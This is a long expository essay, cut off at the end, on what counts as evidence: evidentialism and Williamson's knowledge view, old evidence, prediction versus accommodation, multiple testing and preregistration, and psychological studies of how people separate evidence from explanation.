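The evidence they have in mind is narrower than the signs that interest Achinstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on evidentialism, fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence in the everyday sense of information relevant to a claim, but evidentialists don't think external facts like these justify beliefs. Feldman and Conee discuss a conceited young physicist who is too busy admiring his own talk to notice a senior colleague's devastating objection. They say that if his belief in his theory was justified before the talk, it still is, since the objection isn't part of his evidence.

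People must take all of their evidence into account, and this is the best reason to think that they have a body of evidence before they ask what it supports. In another of Feldman and Conee's examples, Jones sees a bright disc outside his window one evening. He clearly remembers giving his daughter a luminous frisbee, but he likes the idea of visitors from space and manages to believe that he is seeing a flying saucer. Even if the sight of the disc would justify this belief on its own, the sight and the memory together do not. Feldman and Conee call a belief *well-founded* only if it is justified, it fits the evidence on which the person bases it, and it fits every fuller body of evidence the person has.

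Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, gives a more extreme example. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and the claim is that it is odd. A completely reliable device reports that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Of the 26 such numbers, 25 are odd, so the probability of the claim rises from 50% to about 96%. A report that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50 would have the same effect. But the two reports together refute the claim, because the only number that fits both is 50.

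Relevant items can also be hard to recognise in advance. In one of Kelly's examples, a man tells you that his name is Fritz. You then hear that he is a pathological liar, which removes your reason to believe him without suggesting any other name. Later you learn that an enemy of his made up the story about his lying, so you have reason to believe him again. Someone who kept only information about the man's name would have discarded the information about his enemy.

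This is a good argument for having a stock of material that nobody has sorted by claim. The stock also needs a rule for what to admit, because a rumour or a guess should not count towards what a person is justified in believing. "Information", meaning anything observed or recorded, is too broad a term, so philosophers have a reason to call the stock "evidence".

Conee and Feldman count a person's current mental states as evidence, while Williamson counts all and only what the person knows. Williamson objects that if evidence were a matter of someone's inner states, a Holocaust denier could be so consistent and blinkered that his beliefs might fit his evidence very well. Most of the relevant evidence is public, and he could learn it. Writing on evidence in law, Williamson considers a witness who gives Mr Brown a false alibi by testifying that he spent the night with her. Her testimony provides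 as evidence the truth that she said this, not the falsehood that he was with her.

### Having evidence and having evidence for a claim

Williamson equates a person's evidence with what that person knows. In a 2000 book defending this equation, he counted something as evidence *for* a claim, for a given person, if it was part of that person's evidence and raised the probability of the claim. The equation concerns only the first condition, and he doesn't use it to argue that evidence needs no claim. He said explicitly that he was asking what a person's evidence consists of, and he left its relation to claims for separate treatment.

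Williamson later lists three things that evidence does, and each of these also involves claims. Evidence rules out claims that are inconsistent with it, the best claim explains it, and people take it as given when they work out how probable a claim is. *Evidence and Inference* similarly defines evidence as what allows people to make inferences that extend their knowledge, and derives Williamson's equation from this definition.

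"My evidence" therefore works like "ingredients". A cook can have ingredients before deciding what to make, but we call them ingredients because of what she could make with them. Similarly, "my evidence" can refer to material that could support claims, without implying that it already supports any particular one. On this reading, it can be true both that all evidence is evidence for a claim and that people have evidence before they consider any claim.

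The comparison isn't perfect, because some of what people know could never support anything. Everyone who can add knows that 2 + 2 = 4, so on Williamson's view this is part of their evidence. But it isn't evidence for any claim, because its probability is 1 and, as he notes, something with a probability of 1 cannot raise the probability of anything else. Williamson could probably accept this, since he thinks a theory may tidy up the word "evidence" as long as it stays connected to the subject. But it makes "evidence" a less natural name for the stock than "knowledge".

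By the probability definition, however, information that was uncertain before it was learned is always evidence for at least one claim, namely that the information is true. The probability that there were muddy boots in the hall was 22.5% before anyone looked. The householder can raise it to 100% on seeing them, so the boots are evidence that there are muddy boots in the hall. Most people would call this circular, but Williamson accepts it as a harmless limiting case and remarks that counting 0 as a number once went against common sense too. If he is right, anyone who learns something uncertain has evidence for a claim, even if the claim is dull and she never thought of assessing it.

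Brian Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story* that a person's evidence can depend on their interests, which challenges the idea that it is fixed before any question comes up. For example, a host might be entitled to take it as given that a cake contains no nuts when choosing a slice for himself, but not when serving a guest with a life-threatening nut allergy. On a view like this, the host's evidence could change when the guest arrives, even though he has learned nothing new about the cake.

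### Information about something

The contrast between information and evidence also depends on treating information as something that needs no claim. That is true of self-information, which measures only how improbable an event was, but the American philosopher Fred Dretske was interested in a different kind. A ringing doorbell tells people *that* someone is at the door. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske held that a signal r carries the information that s is F when:

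P(s is F | r and k) = 1, but P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing the information is about, F is some property of it, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities.

Dretske's example was a shell game with a peanut under one of four shells. One player has already found the first two shells empty, but a newcomer hasn't seen this. Both then see that the third shell is empty. For the player, the probability that the peanut is under the fourth shell rises from one half to 1, so the empty third shell carries the information that the peanut is there. For the newcomer, the probability rises only from a quarter to a third, so the third shell doesn't carry that information.

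This definition closely resembles the account of evidence as whatever raises a claim's probability. "s is F" is the claim, r is the information in the ordinary sense, and k corresponds to the background. Dretske requires the probability to reach 1, while a Bayesian counts any increase as evidence, so for a Bayesian the empty shell gives the newcomer evidence too. The muddy boots raised the probability that someone walked in the garden only to 67%, so they are evidence of a walk but do not carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that someone walked there.

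If information is always information that something is so, it is as relative to a claim as evidence is. The sharper contrast is between an item, such as a pair of boots or the number on a banknote, and what that item indicates. Information and evidence still differ in two ways. A signal cannot carry the information that something is so unless it is so, whereas evidence can support a false claim, as when somebody skilfully frames an innocent person. And k includes only what the receiver knows, so the fortune teller's prediction cannot help red spots to carry the information that a child has measles, even if the mother believes the prediction.

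The philosopher of science Federica Russo brings the two ideas even closer together by proposing that evidence is *semantic information*, Luciano Floridi's term for data that are well formed, meaningful and true. Like Williamson's view, her proposal would exclude a false alibi but admit the fact that a witness gave one.

Russo's proposal would be too broad as a full definition of evidence. Every correct entry in an old telephone directory is well formed, meaningful and true, yet most of the entries will never matter to any inquiry. An entry that lists a suspect at 12 Mill Lane does count against his claim that he never lived there, even though the directory was printed years before he made the claim. The proposal is more convincing as an account of what evidence consists of, which leaves another theory to explain how evidence relates to claims.

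## Whether the claim must come before the information

An old telephone directory can be evidence about whether someone lied about Mill Lane, even if its compiler never suspected anyone of lying. Yet some scientists and philosophers have held that people need a claim in mind before they can observe anything useful, or that information supports a claim less if it came before the claim.

### Pebbles and beetles

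In September 1861 the economist Henry Fawcett defended the reasoning of *On the Origin of Species* at a scientific meeting in Manchester, where another speaker wished Charles Darwin had published only his facts. In a letter of thanks, *To Henry Fawcett*, Darwin recalled people saying thirty years earlier that geologists should only observe and not theorise. Somebody had remarked that a geologist who took this advice might as well sit in a gravel pit, counting pebbles and noting their colours. Darwin thought that an observation is useful only if it counts "for or against some view", and he was surprised that anyone could miss this.

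The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point to physics students in Vienna. In *Science* (1962), he recalls beginning a lecture by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He also tells of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notes to the Royal Society as evidence. Popper concludes that observations, unlike beetles, are not worth collecting.

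Darwin's own letter mentions a counterexample. A man in Moscow, whom the editors of Darwin's correspondence identify as Hermann Trautschold, had sent him a pamphlet. Trautschold had known for several years of many transitional forms among the Jurassic fossils near Moscow, but he set no value on the specimens until he read the *Origin* in German. He then described a series of ammonites that he believed showed one species shading into another. Darwin's pencilled notes on the pamphlet are about which bed of rock each form came from, and Trautschold fortunately had that information.

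Popper could reply that nobody collects fossils without some interest in them. A security camera is a harder case, because it records a street all night whatever happens there, and the police may later use the recording to check an alibi that nobody had given at the time of filming. Popper's remarks about an imaginary learning machine suggest an answer. He says its makers would have to decide in advance what belongs to its world and which things count as alike. Similarly, somebody chose in advance where to point the camera.

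But someone can point a camera without making a claim. Popper's argument shows that observers need an interest or a point of view, but not that they need the particular claim their observations will end up supporting. He accepts this. Asked whether the hypothesis or the observation comes first, he answers "an earlier kind of hypothesis", and he grants that the observations a hypothesis is meant to explain came before it. Darwin's "some view" doesn't specify a particular claim either, and Leonelli's definition of data requires only that people expect the material to support some claim or other.

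### Mercury and general relativity

Cases like Trautschold's are a problem for the definition of evidence as whatever raises a claim's probability. Trautschold already knew about the fossils when he read Darwin, so learning about them could not have made him more confident in Darwin's theory.

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, turned this into a general objection, now called the *problem of old evidence*. His main example is Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves a little with each orbit. In the mid-nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that it moves more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess. Other physicists found this argument very forceful, and Glymour guesses that without it the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919.

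By 1915, however, physicists already knew about the excess. If E is the excess and T is the theory, then P(E) was 1. Something certain is also certain given the theory, so P(E | T) was 1 too, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

Physicists were already certain of the excess in Mercury's orbit, so it leaves the theory exactly as probable as before. Even if they had been only 99% sure, it could have multiplied the theory's probability by at most 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%. The same problem arises in other cases, because Copernicus argued from observations astronomers had made over thousands of years, and Newton argued from laws Kepler had already established.

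The most natural reply is to use the probability that E would have had if nobody had known it. The British philosopher Colin Howson proposed this in the 1980s. A woman who tosses a coin three times and gets two heads still uses the probability that result had beforehand, rather than setting it at 1 because it has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 10%. Setting aside what he knows about Mercury, he thinks an excess of the observed size has a probability of 1 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. The excess then raises the theory's probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%.

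It is hard to say where the 0.05 should come from. A coin lands at a definite moment, but astronomers became confident of Mercury's excess gradually. Around 1890 Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure than Le Verrier had. Both had approximated an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole excess might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle ruled this out only in 1912, when he got almost the same figure as Newcomb by a different method.

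Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that E may be hard to separate from other beliefs. A physicist who tried to forget the excess but remembered Newcomb's calculations could work it out again. In some cases, nobody would have thought of the theory without E. This reply can therefore show that the excess supports the theory, but not how strongly.

Another reply is that physicists did learn something new in 1915, that general relativity *implies* the excess. Daniel Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto each developed this idea in 1983. It fits the history, since even Einstein had to work out what his theory implied. But Bayesians would have to give up their usual assumption that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The new information is also about the theory, not Mercury, and it soon becomes old itself. Physicists today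 have long known both the excess and its derivation, yet they still regard Mercury as evidence for Einstein's theory.

Jeffrey's version has another problem. He assumed that a theory becomes no less probable when people learn that it implies some definite result about E, right or wrong. Suppose the theory seems equally likely beforehand to imply the right result or the wrong one. Implying the wrong result would make the theory false, so to make up for that possibility, learning that it implies the right one must at least double its probability. The probability of a theory that starts above 50% cannot double, so the assumption cannot hold for it. Sprenger sees no reason why old evidence should be unable to support probable theories.

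Sprenger's own solution combines the two replies. What is learned is still that the theory implies E, but he assesses it with the probabilities of an imagined scientist who understands the theory but lacks the full record of observations. He assumes, among other things, that if a theory is false, learning that it implies an event should not change anyone's confidence in that event. For example, nobody should become more confident that something will happen on hearing that Nostradamus predicted it. He leaves for later work the question of why the excess is still evidence today.

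Howson has since argued that replies like Garber's cannot work and that ordinary Bayesian theory never needed them. The astronomer William Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, likewise traces Glymour's problem to an elementary error.

They seem to be right that the problem is less serious than it looks. A likelihood describes how strongly a claim leads people to expect something, not how sure they are that it happened. The probability of muddy boots after a walk was 0.6, and it stayed 0.6 when the householder opened the door and saw them. The real difficulty is finding the likelihood of E if the theory is *false*, which depends on the rival theories, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

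Glymour instead thinks that evidence bears on a theory because of a structural connection between the two, and that degrees of belief matter little. In Kelly's terms, Mercury's excess precession may always have been indicator evidence for general relativity, but it gave physicists a reason to believe the theory only once somebody could see the connection.

### Predictions and later fits

Even people who accept that old information can be evidence often think that a successful prediction supports a claim more. Popper was struck by the risk Einstein took, because eclipse photographs showing no bending of starlight would have refuted his theory. By contrast, when Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold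 experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over whether the claim must come first to William Whewell, who argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill retorted that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". Most philosophers now say that a theory predicts a result if nobody designed the theory to fit it, whichever came first. By this standard, Einstein predicted the excess precession of Mercury's orbit, since he seems not to have used it to build general relativity.

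Patrick Maher has perhaps the best argument for prediction. Someone watches 99 tosses of a coin, which look random, then writes down the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Someone else writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the forecaster about the last toss, but hardly anyone would trust the watcher. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in a billion billion billion. Even if we had thought there was only a one-in-a-trillion chance that a reliable way of forecasting coins existed, it would be a far better explanation than luck.

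The best argument that the claim need not come first is that the claim and the tosses are the same in both cases, and only what we learn about the person differs. John Maynard Keynes similarly argued in 1921 that people who propose a claim in advance usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground, rather than the timing, adds the support. If the claim is only a guess, its timing adds nothing. Marc Lange's variation on Maher's example supports this view. If the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, the watcher's forecast of the next toss is about as believable as the forecaster's, because anyone can see the pattern.

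Howson showed that a claim designed to fit the data can be very well supported. Suppose somebody draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. The claim that about 30% of the tickets are black is based on the draws, and they are excellent evidence for it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, points out an absurd consequence of counting only predictions as evidence. If scientists revised a well-supported theory to fit one more result, the revised theory would have no support, because they would have designed it to fit all the results.

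Dellsén also finds an advantage in information that comes before the claim. A dishonest scientist can fake results to match a prediction, but nobody can have faked data to suit a claim that did not yet exist. This is one reason to trust the telephone directory over a record that somebody produces after the suspect has told his story.

Keynes's side has the stronger argument, though prediction can still be a sign that a claim has other merits. It may show that the forecaster has a good method, as in Maher's case, or that nobody could adjust the claim to fit the data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only when the method does not guard against *overfitting* (matching the errors in the data as well as the pattern). Roger White thinks that prediction carries some weight even for scientists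 who know everything relevant, because they can never be sure how reliable their methods are.

John Worrall's example from the wave theory of light shows that the same information can be good evidence for one claim and hardly evidence for another. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the spacing of the light and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. If light is a wave, the bands are good evidence that sodium light has that wavelength. But they are hardly evidence that light is a wave, because a different spacing would have led physicists to a different wavelength.

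### Twenty tests

In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study of how infant training affects later behaviour. Researchers had compared many early experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some correlations would probably have been high by chance.

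Suppose a team tests 20 such links, none of which is real, at the 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false findings is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a chance of about 64% of at least one. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) warns against a common way of doing this by accident, in which researchers get a disappointing result from their whole dataset and then test 20 parts of it. They should expect one of those parts to look significant by chance.

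Scientists often blame false findings on the order of events. In 1998 Norbert Kerr coined the word "HARKing", for hypothesizing after the results are known. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes the classic case as fitting a claim to an interesting result and then reporting it as if it had come first. But a team that writes down 20 claims in advance, tests them all and publishes only the one that succeeds still has a 64% chance of a false finding. If someone instead takes a ten-year-old dataset, forms one claim without looking at the data, and reports the test whatever it shows, the chance is only 5%, even though the data came first.

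| | One test, reported whatever the result | Twenty tests, only findings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims written before anyone collected the data | 5% | 64% |
| Claims written afterwards, without looking at the data | 5% | 64% |

The order matters only because people who see the information first can choose a claim to fit it. Someone who has looked through the data can pick the one claim out of 20 that fits and never test the other 19. This can happen without dishonesty, since hindsight makes people feel they expected the result all along.

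How much a selected finding shows depends on the claim. Suppose each test would detect a real link 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. A finding from a single planned test is then 16 times as probable if the link is real as if it is not (0.8 / 0.05). If readers learn only that a study of 20 links found at least one, that result has a probability of 64% if none of the links is real and 92% if exactly one is. The ratio is about 1.4, so the result is very weak evidence that any of the links is real.

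For the link the team reports, say between weaning and nail biting, the likelihood ratio is still 16. If the tests are independent, the other 19 results don't affect it. A Bayesian would add that a link from a long, speculative list was improbable to begin with. If its prior probability was 1%, the finding raises it only to about 14%.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, the critic of the law of likelihood, thinks this leaves out what went wrong. In *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence* (2000), she argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*. The data must fit the claim, and the procedure must have had a very low probability of producing so good a fit if the claim were false. That probability depends on results that might have occurred but didn't. A likelihood ratio is calculated only from the result that did occur,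 so it stays at 16 however long the team searched.

One of Mayo's examples is Joseph Weber, who announced in the late 1960s that he had detected gravitational waves. His critics suspected that he had examined his data before deciding what pattern would count as a signal. Anyone who searches long enough will find some pattern that looks remarkable, so his procedure could easily have produced one even if there were no waves. Other researchers did not find the effect in their own data.

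Mayo says that researchers can also start with data and work up to a claim. In another of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, someone averages a class's test scores and claims that the result is the class average. The claim comes from the data, but it has passed a severe test because a false claim about the average would almost certainly not fit the scores.

Mayo and her opponents agree that order is not in itself a fault. They disagree about whether the search weakens the evidence for the link between weaning and nail biting. If that link is not real, it has a 5% chance of passing its own test, however many others the team tries. The 64% is the chance that at least one claim passes. Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the class average and another for cases like Kish's. Mayo replies that both express the same idea.

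Her approach makes most sense for readers who see only the published finding, since the team chose that finding because it passed. Readers can manage with likelihoods if they have all 20 results and a reasonable idea of how probable each link was, but few readers of a scientific paper have both.

### Registering the claim in advance

In *preregistration*, researchers publish a time-stamped plan of their claims and analyses before a study begins, so that readers can see what they later left out or changed. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo agrees with the psychologist Daniël Lakens that the practice needs a justification from the philosophy of science. Lakens's justification is that it helps others judge how severe a test was.

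Rubin (2025) disputes this in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*. He accepts that a plan can help people judge severity in Mayo's sense, but not if researchers are allowed to depart from it. He also argues that a plan doesn't help with severity in Popper's sense, which depends on the theory and not on how often a procedure goes wrong. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) makes a similar distinction for "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

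Popper's lecture gives Rubin only partial support. Popper calls a prediction risky if people who did not know the theory would have expected it to fail, and anyone can check that afterwards. But in a footnote he says that scientists must lay down "beforehand" which observations would refute a theory. Otherwise its supporters can reinterpret whatever happens.

A claim formed after seeing the data can still be refuted by new data. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) criticises Kerr's 1998 paper for a heading which states that such claims fail Popper's criterion, when the text below it says only that they fail "in a narrow, temporal sense". Trautschold formed his claim about the ammonites after seeing the fossils, but fossils from other beds could have proved him wrong.

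Researchers may also have good reasons to depart from a plan. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) shows that even an ideal Bayesian may want to run unregistered analyses after seeing the data, and it develops methods for drawing valid conclusions from them. These methods correct for how the analysis was chosen, so researchers don't have to discard every idea they got from the data.

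## Whether people can tell evidence for a claim from an explanation of it

Researchers who get an idea from their data still have to distinguish the two, because the idea can be wrong even if the data are right. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn has long argued that many people find this hard. She holds that good reasoning consists of coordinating theories with evidence. A theory can be any everyday belief about what causes what, such as the belief that children fail at school because their parents take no interest. To coordinate it with evidence, people have to treat it as something that could be false, ask what would show that it is false, and keep or change it accordingly. Kuhn and Pearsall (2000), in *Developmental Origins of Scientific Thinking*, defined scientific thinking as coordinating theories with evidence under conscious control.

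Kuhn and Pearsall showed children aged four to six several picture stories, including one about a race. One runner had fancy running shoes, and in the last picture he was grinning and holding a trophy. When asked how they knew he had won, the younger children often answered that he had fast sneakers. According to Kuhn (2001), in *How Do People Know?*, these children had merged two questions, "How do you know?" and "Why is it so?" Even after the experimenters prompted them by asking how they could be sure, four-year-olds mentioned evidence such as the trophy for less than a third of the stories, while six-year-olds did so for most of them.

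The shoes are also evidence under the probability definition, since good shoes presumably make a win a little more likely. But the trophy is much stronger evidence, and anyone who has seen it learns almost nothing more about the result from the shoes.

### Asking for evidence and getting a story

Kuhn's best-known study, *The Skills of Argument* (1991), suggests that many adults make a similar mistake. According to *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn* (Baron, 1992), Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69, half men and half women. Half had been to college or were heading there. She asked them why prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school, and what causes unemployment. Then she asked how they knew, what evidence they would give to convince someone else, what a person who disagreed might say, and what evidence would prove their own view wrong.

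Almost everyone had a theory, but many answered the questions about evidence by retelling the theory at greater length. Kuhn called these answers *pseudoevidence*. An example is an explanation of how a parent's lack of interest could lead a child to fail. Proposing to compare the children of interested and uninterested parents would count as *genuine evidence*, even if nobody has made the comparison. Genuine evidence had to be distinguishable from a description of how the cause works, and it had to bear on whether the theory was correct. Analogies and arguments against other causes could qualify.

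About half of the answers to each kind of question succeeded. On school failure, 66% of the college group and 29% of the others gave genuine evidence. But *Differentiating Theories from Evidence* (Barchfeld and Sodian, 2009) reports that only 16% of Kuhn's interviewees did so consistently. This figure is lower partly because the standard is stricter. If "consistently" means on all three topics, a person with an even chance of succeeding on each would succeed on all three only one time in eight.

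Knowing the subject didn't help. Kuhn also interviewed five teachers and five parole officers, who did no better on school failure and crime than other people. Five graduate students in philosophy succeeded on every question. Most people said that the support they had offered proved their theory, and their confidence was unrelated to how good that support was.

At the end, Kuhn gave people some information. One item described a single prisoner or pupil and mentioned no possible causes. Another reported a study of 25 prisoners or pupils in which different experts found evidence for three different causes, with no comparison group. Neither item could help anyone choose between theories, but most people took both as support for what they already believed. Only the philosophers uniformly called the information useless. Baron wonders what they would have said about useful evidence, which is a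 fair question because someone who dismissed all evidence would have given the same answer.

Kuhn traces these failures partly to what people think knowledge is. Most of her interviewees thought experts could know the causes for certain and that they themselves already did. Others thought conflicting theories could all be right, and one said that nobody can prove an opinion wrong. Only 14% of the college group and 5% of everyone else thought certainty was impossible but that people could still compare theories on their merits. People who think a question is already settled or can't be settled have less reason to look for evidence.

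### How much a plausible story is worth

Baron admired the study but thought that Kuhn had wrongly distinguished explanation from evidence. A description of how a cause works can itself be evidence that it does. His example is the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer. If living tissue contains nothing that could respond to such fields, even a correlation between fields and cancer is probably due to something else. Finding particles in the tissue that respond to magnets would therefore make the claim more believable.

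This is right in principle, but most of the stories people tell are probably very weak evidence. Suppose people could think of a plausible story for 99% of true causal claims and 90% of false ones. Having a story would then multiply a claim's odds by only 1.1, while failing to find one would divide them by 10. This fits Baron's remark that scientists worry less about a supposed danger when nobody can say how it would work. It also fits Kuhn's view that a story gives no basis for choosing between rival theories, because the rivals usually have stories too. The particles in Baron's example are different, since somebody would have to look for them and might not find any.

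Baron also defends people who, when asked for evidence against their theory, offered another theory. Kuhn counted this as only partly successful, but in a criminal trial an alternative account of what happened can be a powerful argument for the defence. If the defence can't come up with one, the accused is more likely to be guilty.

He considered whether the interviewees had misunderstood Kuhn's questions, since some people suggested a remedy when asked for another cause. He thinks Kuhn would answer that they knew what the words meant and had heard most of the questions in several forms, so they probably didn't see why the difference mattered. That may be true, but it is hard to test with an interview alone.

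### When the facts are not to hand

Sarah Brem and Lance Rips, psychologists at Northwestern University, suspected that people told stories because they had no evidence to offer. Few people know of any studies of why prisoners return to crime, and Kuhn's participants may not have realized they could describe a study nobody had done. Brem and Rips tested this in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (1995) with 20 people who had completed at least two years of college. Half answered Kuhn's question about what evidence they would give. The other half had to describe the *ideal* evidence, imagining they could get any information they needed.

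Excluding answers that fitted neither category, 35% of the first group's answers were genuine evidence, compared with 58% of the second group's. If every answer is counted, the increase is smaller, from about 29% to 42%. Many people in the second group said only that they would consult experts or journals, without saying what they expected to find there. People who gave explanations were about equally satisfied with them in both groups. If they had known that an explanation was weaker than evidence, those in the second group, who were free to imagine anything, should have been less satisfied with one.

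Brem and Rips then asked students to rate evidence that other people had written. In one experiment, 24 students saw a single piece of evidence for each opinion. In another, 20 students saw eight kinds of evidence for the same opinion on one page and could compare them. These are some of the average ratings, with 7 as the strongest:

| What the students rated | One item per opinion | Eight items side by side |
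|---|---|---|
| A general story of how the cause works | 4.09 | 3.24 |
| A story about one particular case | 4.25 | 2.96 |
| An argument against rival causes | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Several cases with and without the cause | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| A field study that assigned people at random | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Students who saw only a story rated it almost as highly as others rated a randomised study. When students could see both, they rated the stories lower. Brem and Rips conclude that people understand the difference between explanation and evidence but distinguish them less clearly when they lack information or can't think of alternatives. They add that relying on a plausible story may be sensible when a parent or teacher has to act quickly and no statistics exist.

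In 2000 they published a longer article on the same question. Barchfeld and Sodian report that 68% of the people in that study produced genuine evidence when prompted to imagine the strongest possible evidence. Kuhn accepted that the preference for explanation depends on the context and disappears among very able undergraduates. This changes her conclusion, because the 1991 interviews can no longer show that most people lack the idea of evidence, only that they often fail to use it without help.

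Barchfeld and Sodian tested how much help people need to tell evidence from explanation. They gave 170 Germans, aged about 15 or 22, everyday theories, such as that more teenagers smoke because they breathed other people's smoke as children. Participants graded several arguments for each theory as a teacher would, chose the best one and explained their choice. More than 80% of the adults chose an argument that kept theory and evidence apart. But only 49% of the university students consistently graded the valid arguments above the flawed ones, and only adults with a university education could explain their choice. Nobody had to invent evidence, so a lack of facts can't fully explain people's difficulty.

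Kuhn and Mark Felton found a similar gap between choosing an argument and knowing what is good about it. They gave eighth graders, community college students and graduate students two arguments for the claim that advertisements lead teenagers to smoke. One gave an explanation, that the advertisements show a good-looking man whom teenagers would like to resemble. The other gave evidence, that smoking went down after a ban on television advertising. When asked about the strengths of arguments that give evidence, 11% to 76% of participants, depending on the group, mentioned that such an argument reports something that really happened. At most 26% of any group mentioned that an explanation might be false, and at most 10% mentioned that evidence might not explain why the claim is true.

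### A turtle and a blowfish

Brem and Rips treat explanation as a fallback for people who have no evidence. The psychologist Barbara Koslowski and colleagues gave it a more important role in 2008, arguing that information becomes evidence when an explanation can fit it into a causal framework. This resembles Longino's view that people need background beliefs to connect spots with measles.

An example from an experiment with children shows how an explanation can make a fact relevant. When a predator approaches a snapping turtle on land, the turtle stands up on its hind legs. Predators swim away from a blowfish that has puffed itself up to twice its usual size. This seems to have nothing to do with turtles until someone suggests that the turtle stands up to look larger. The blowfish then becomes relevant because it shows that looking larger can drive predators away.

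In *How Helpful is this Observation?*, Danovitch, Mills and colleagues gave 48 children explanations like this one and asked how helpful various observations would be for finding out whether each explanation was right. Children aged nine and ten rated the puffed-up blowfish as more helpful than the fact that snapping turtles like muddy lakes, but those aged seven and eight rated the two about equally. The younger children may have judged relevance partly by whether an observation mentioned a turtle, while the older ones were better at looking for the same cause in another animal. All the children heard an explanation first, so the study did not test whether any of them would have seen why the blowfish was relevant without it.

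If Koslowski and her colleagues are right, Kuhn separates explanation from evidence too sharply. Describing how a parent's lack of interest leads to failure at school is then a useful first step towards finding evidence, because it identifies what to look for, such as whether the child does any homework.

It is still only a first step, because the suggestion about the turtle makes the blowfish relevant but doesn't show the suggestion is true. People with a false explanation can also find plenty of information that seems to fit it. And the blowfish may have been indicator evidence all along, in which case the explanation only helped people notice it.

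### Evidence, fact or hypothesis

Kuhn's work assumes that people who understand the difference can agree on which statements are evidence. Ranney, Schank and colleagues (1994), in *I Know One When I See One*, doubted this. They asked ten undergraduates and nine experts on reasoning to rate, from 1 to 9, how good an example of evidence each statement was and how good an example of a hypothesis it was. Some statements stood alone, such as "President John F. Kennedy was assassinated". Others came from a story about aggressive dogs, in which one team of researchers blames the owners and another blames a missing chemical.

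If people treated evidence and hypothesis as opposites, the two ratings would have a correlation close to −1. For statements on their own, the correlation was −0.03 among the undergraduates and −0.28 among the experts. When the statements were in a story, it was −0.41 and −0.66. After about five hours of lessons and practice with a computer program for building arguments, the undergraduates reached −0.63, close to the experts' −0.66. But the experts did not agree much with each other, even on the statements in the story, where the correlation between their ratings was only 0.42 for evidence and 0.54 for hypothesis.

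People disagreed about the Kennedy statement in particular. Many called it evidence. A professor of cognitive psychology thought it could be a hypothesis, since the victim could conceivably have been a double. A philosopher of science called it a fact and gave every isolated statement the lowest rating as evidence. He explained that evidence counts for or against a theory, whereas a fact is largely independent of theories.

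If evidence is relative to a claim, the philosopher was right to refuse, because nobody had said what the isolated statements were meant to be evidence for. The ratings for those statements may have been scattered only because people assumed different claims. The story helped by supplying claims, but it supplied two rival ones, so raters may still have had different claims in mind. For example, the statement that some dogs have an aggressive disorder is what both teams want to explain, and it favours neither.

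The study was small, and Ranney and colleagues did not test Kuhn's distinction. Kuhn's coders already knew which theory each person was defending and only had to decide whether an answer bore on it. But if experts use the word "evidence" this loosely, some of her interviewees may have taken a request for evidence as a request to say more.

### Algebra and earnings

Genuine evidence can still be weak. The fall in smoking after the advertising ban is evidence that the ban reduced smoking, but health warnings or higher prices might have caused the fall instead. Kuhn (2007), in *Jumping to Conclusions*, complains that people connect two events as cause and effect on little or no evidence and then act on the connection. Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, use the term *causal theory error* for one form of this,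 inferring a cause from a correlation.

In one study, 97 third- and fourth-year students in a psychology course on research methods read short news reports about correlations. One report described a survey which found that students who listened to music while studying had higher test scores, and the researchers advised everyone to do the same. Before any teaching, 48% of the students rated such reports above the midpoint for how well the reported study supported its claim.

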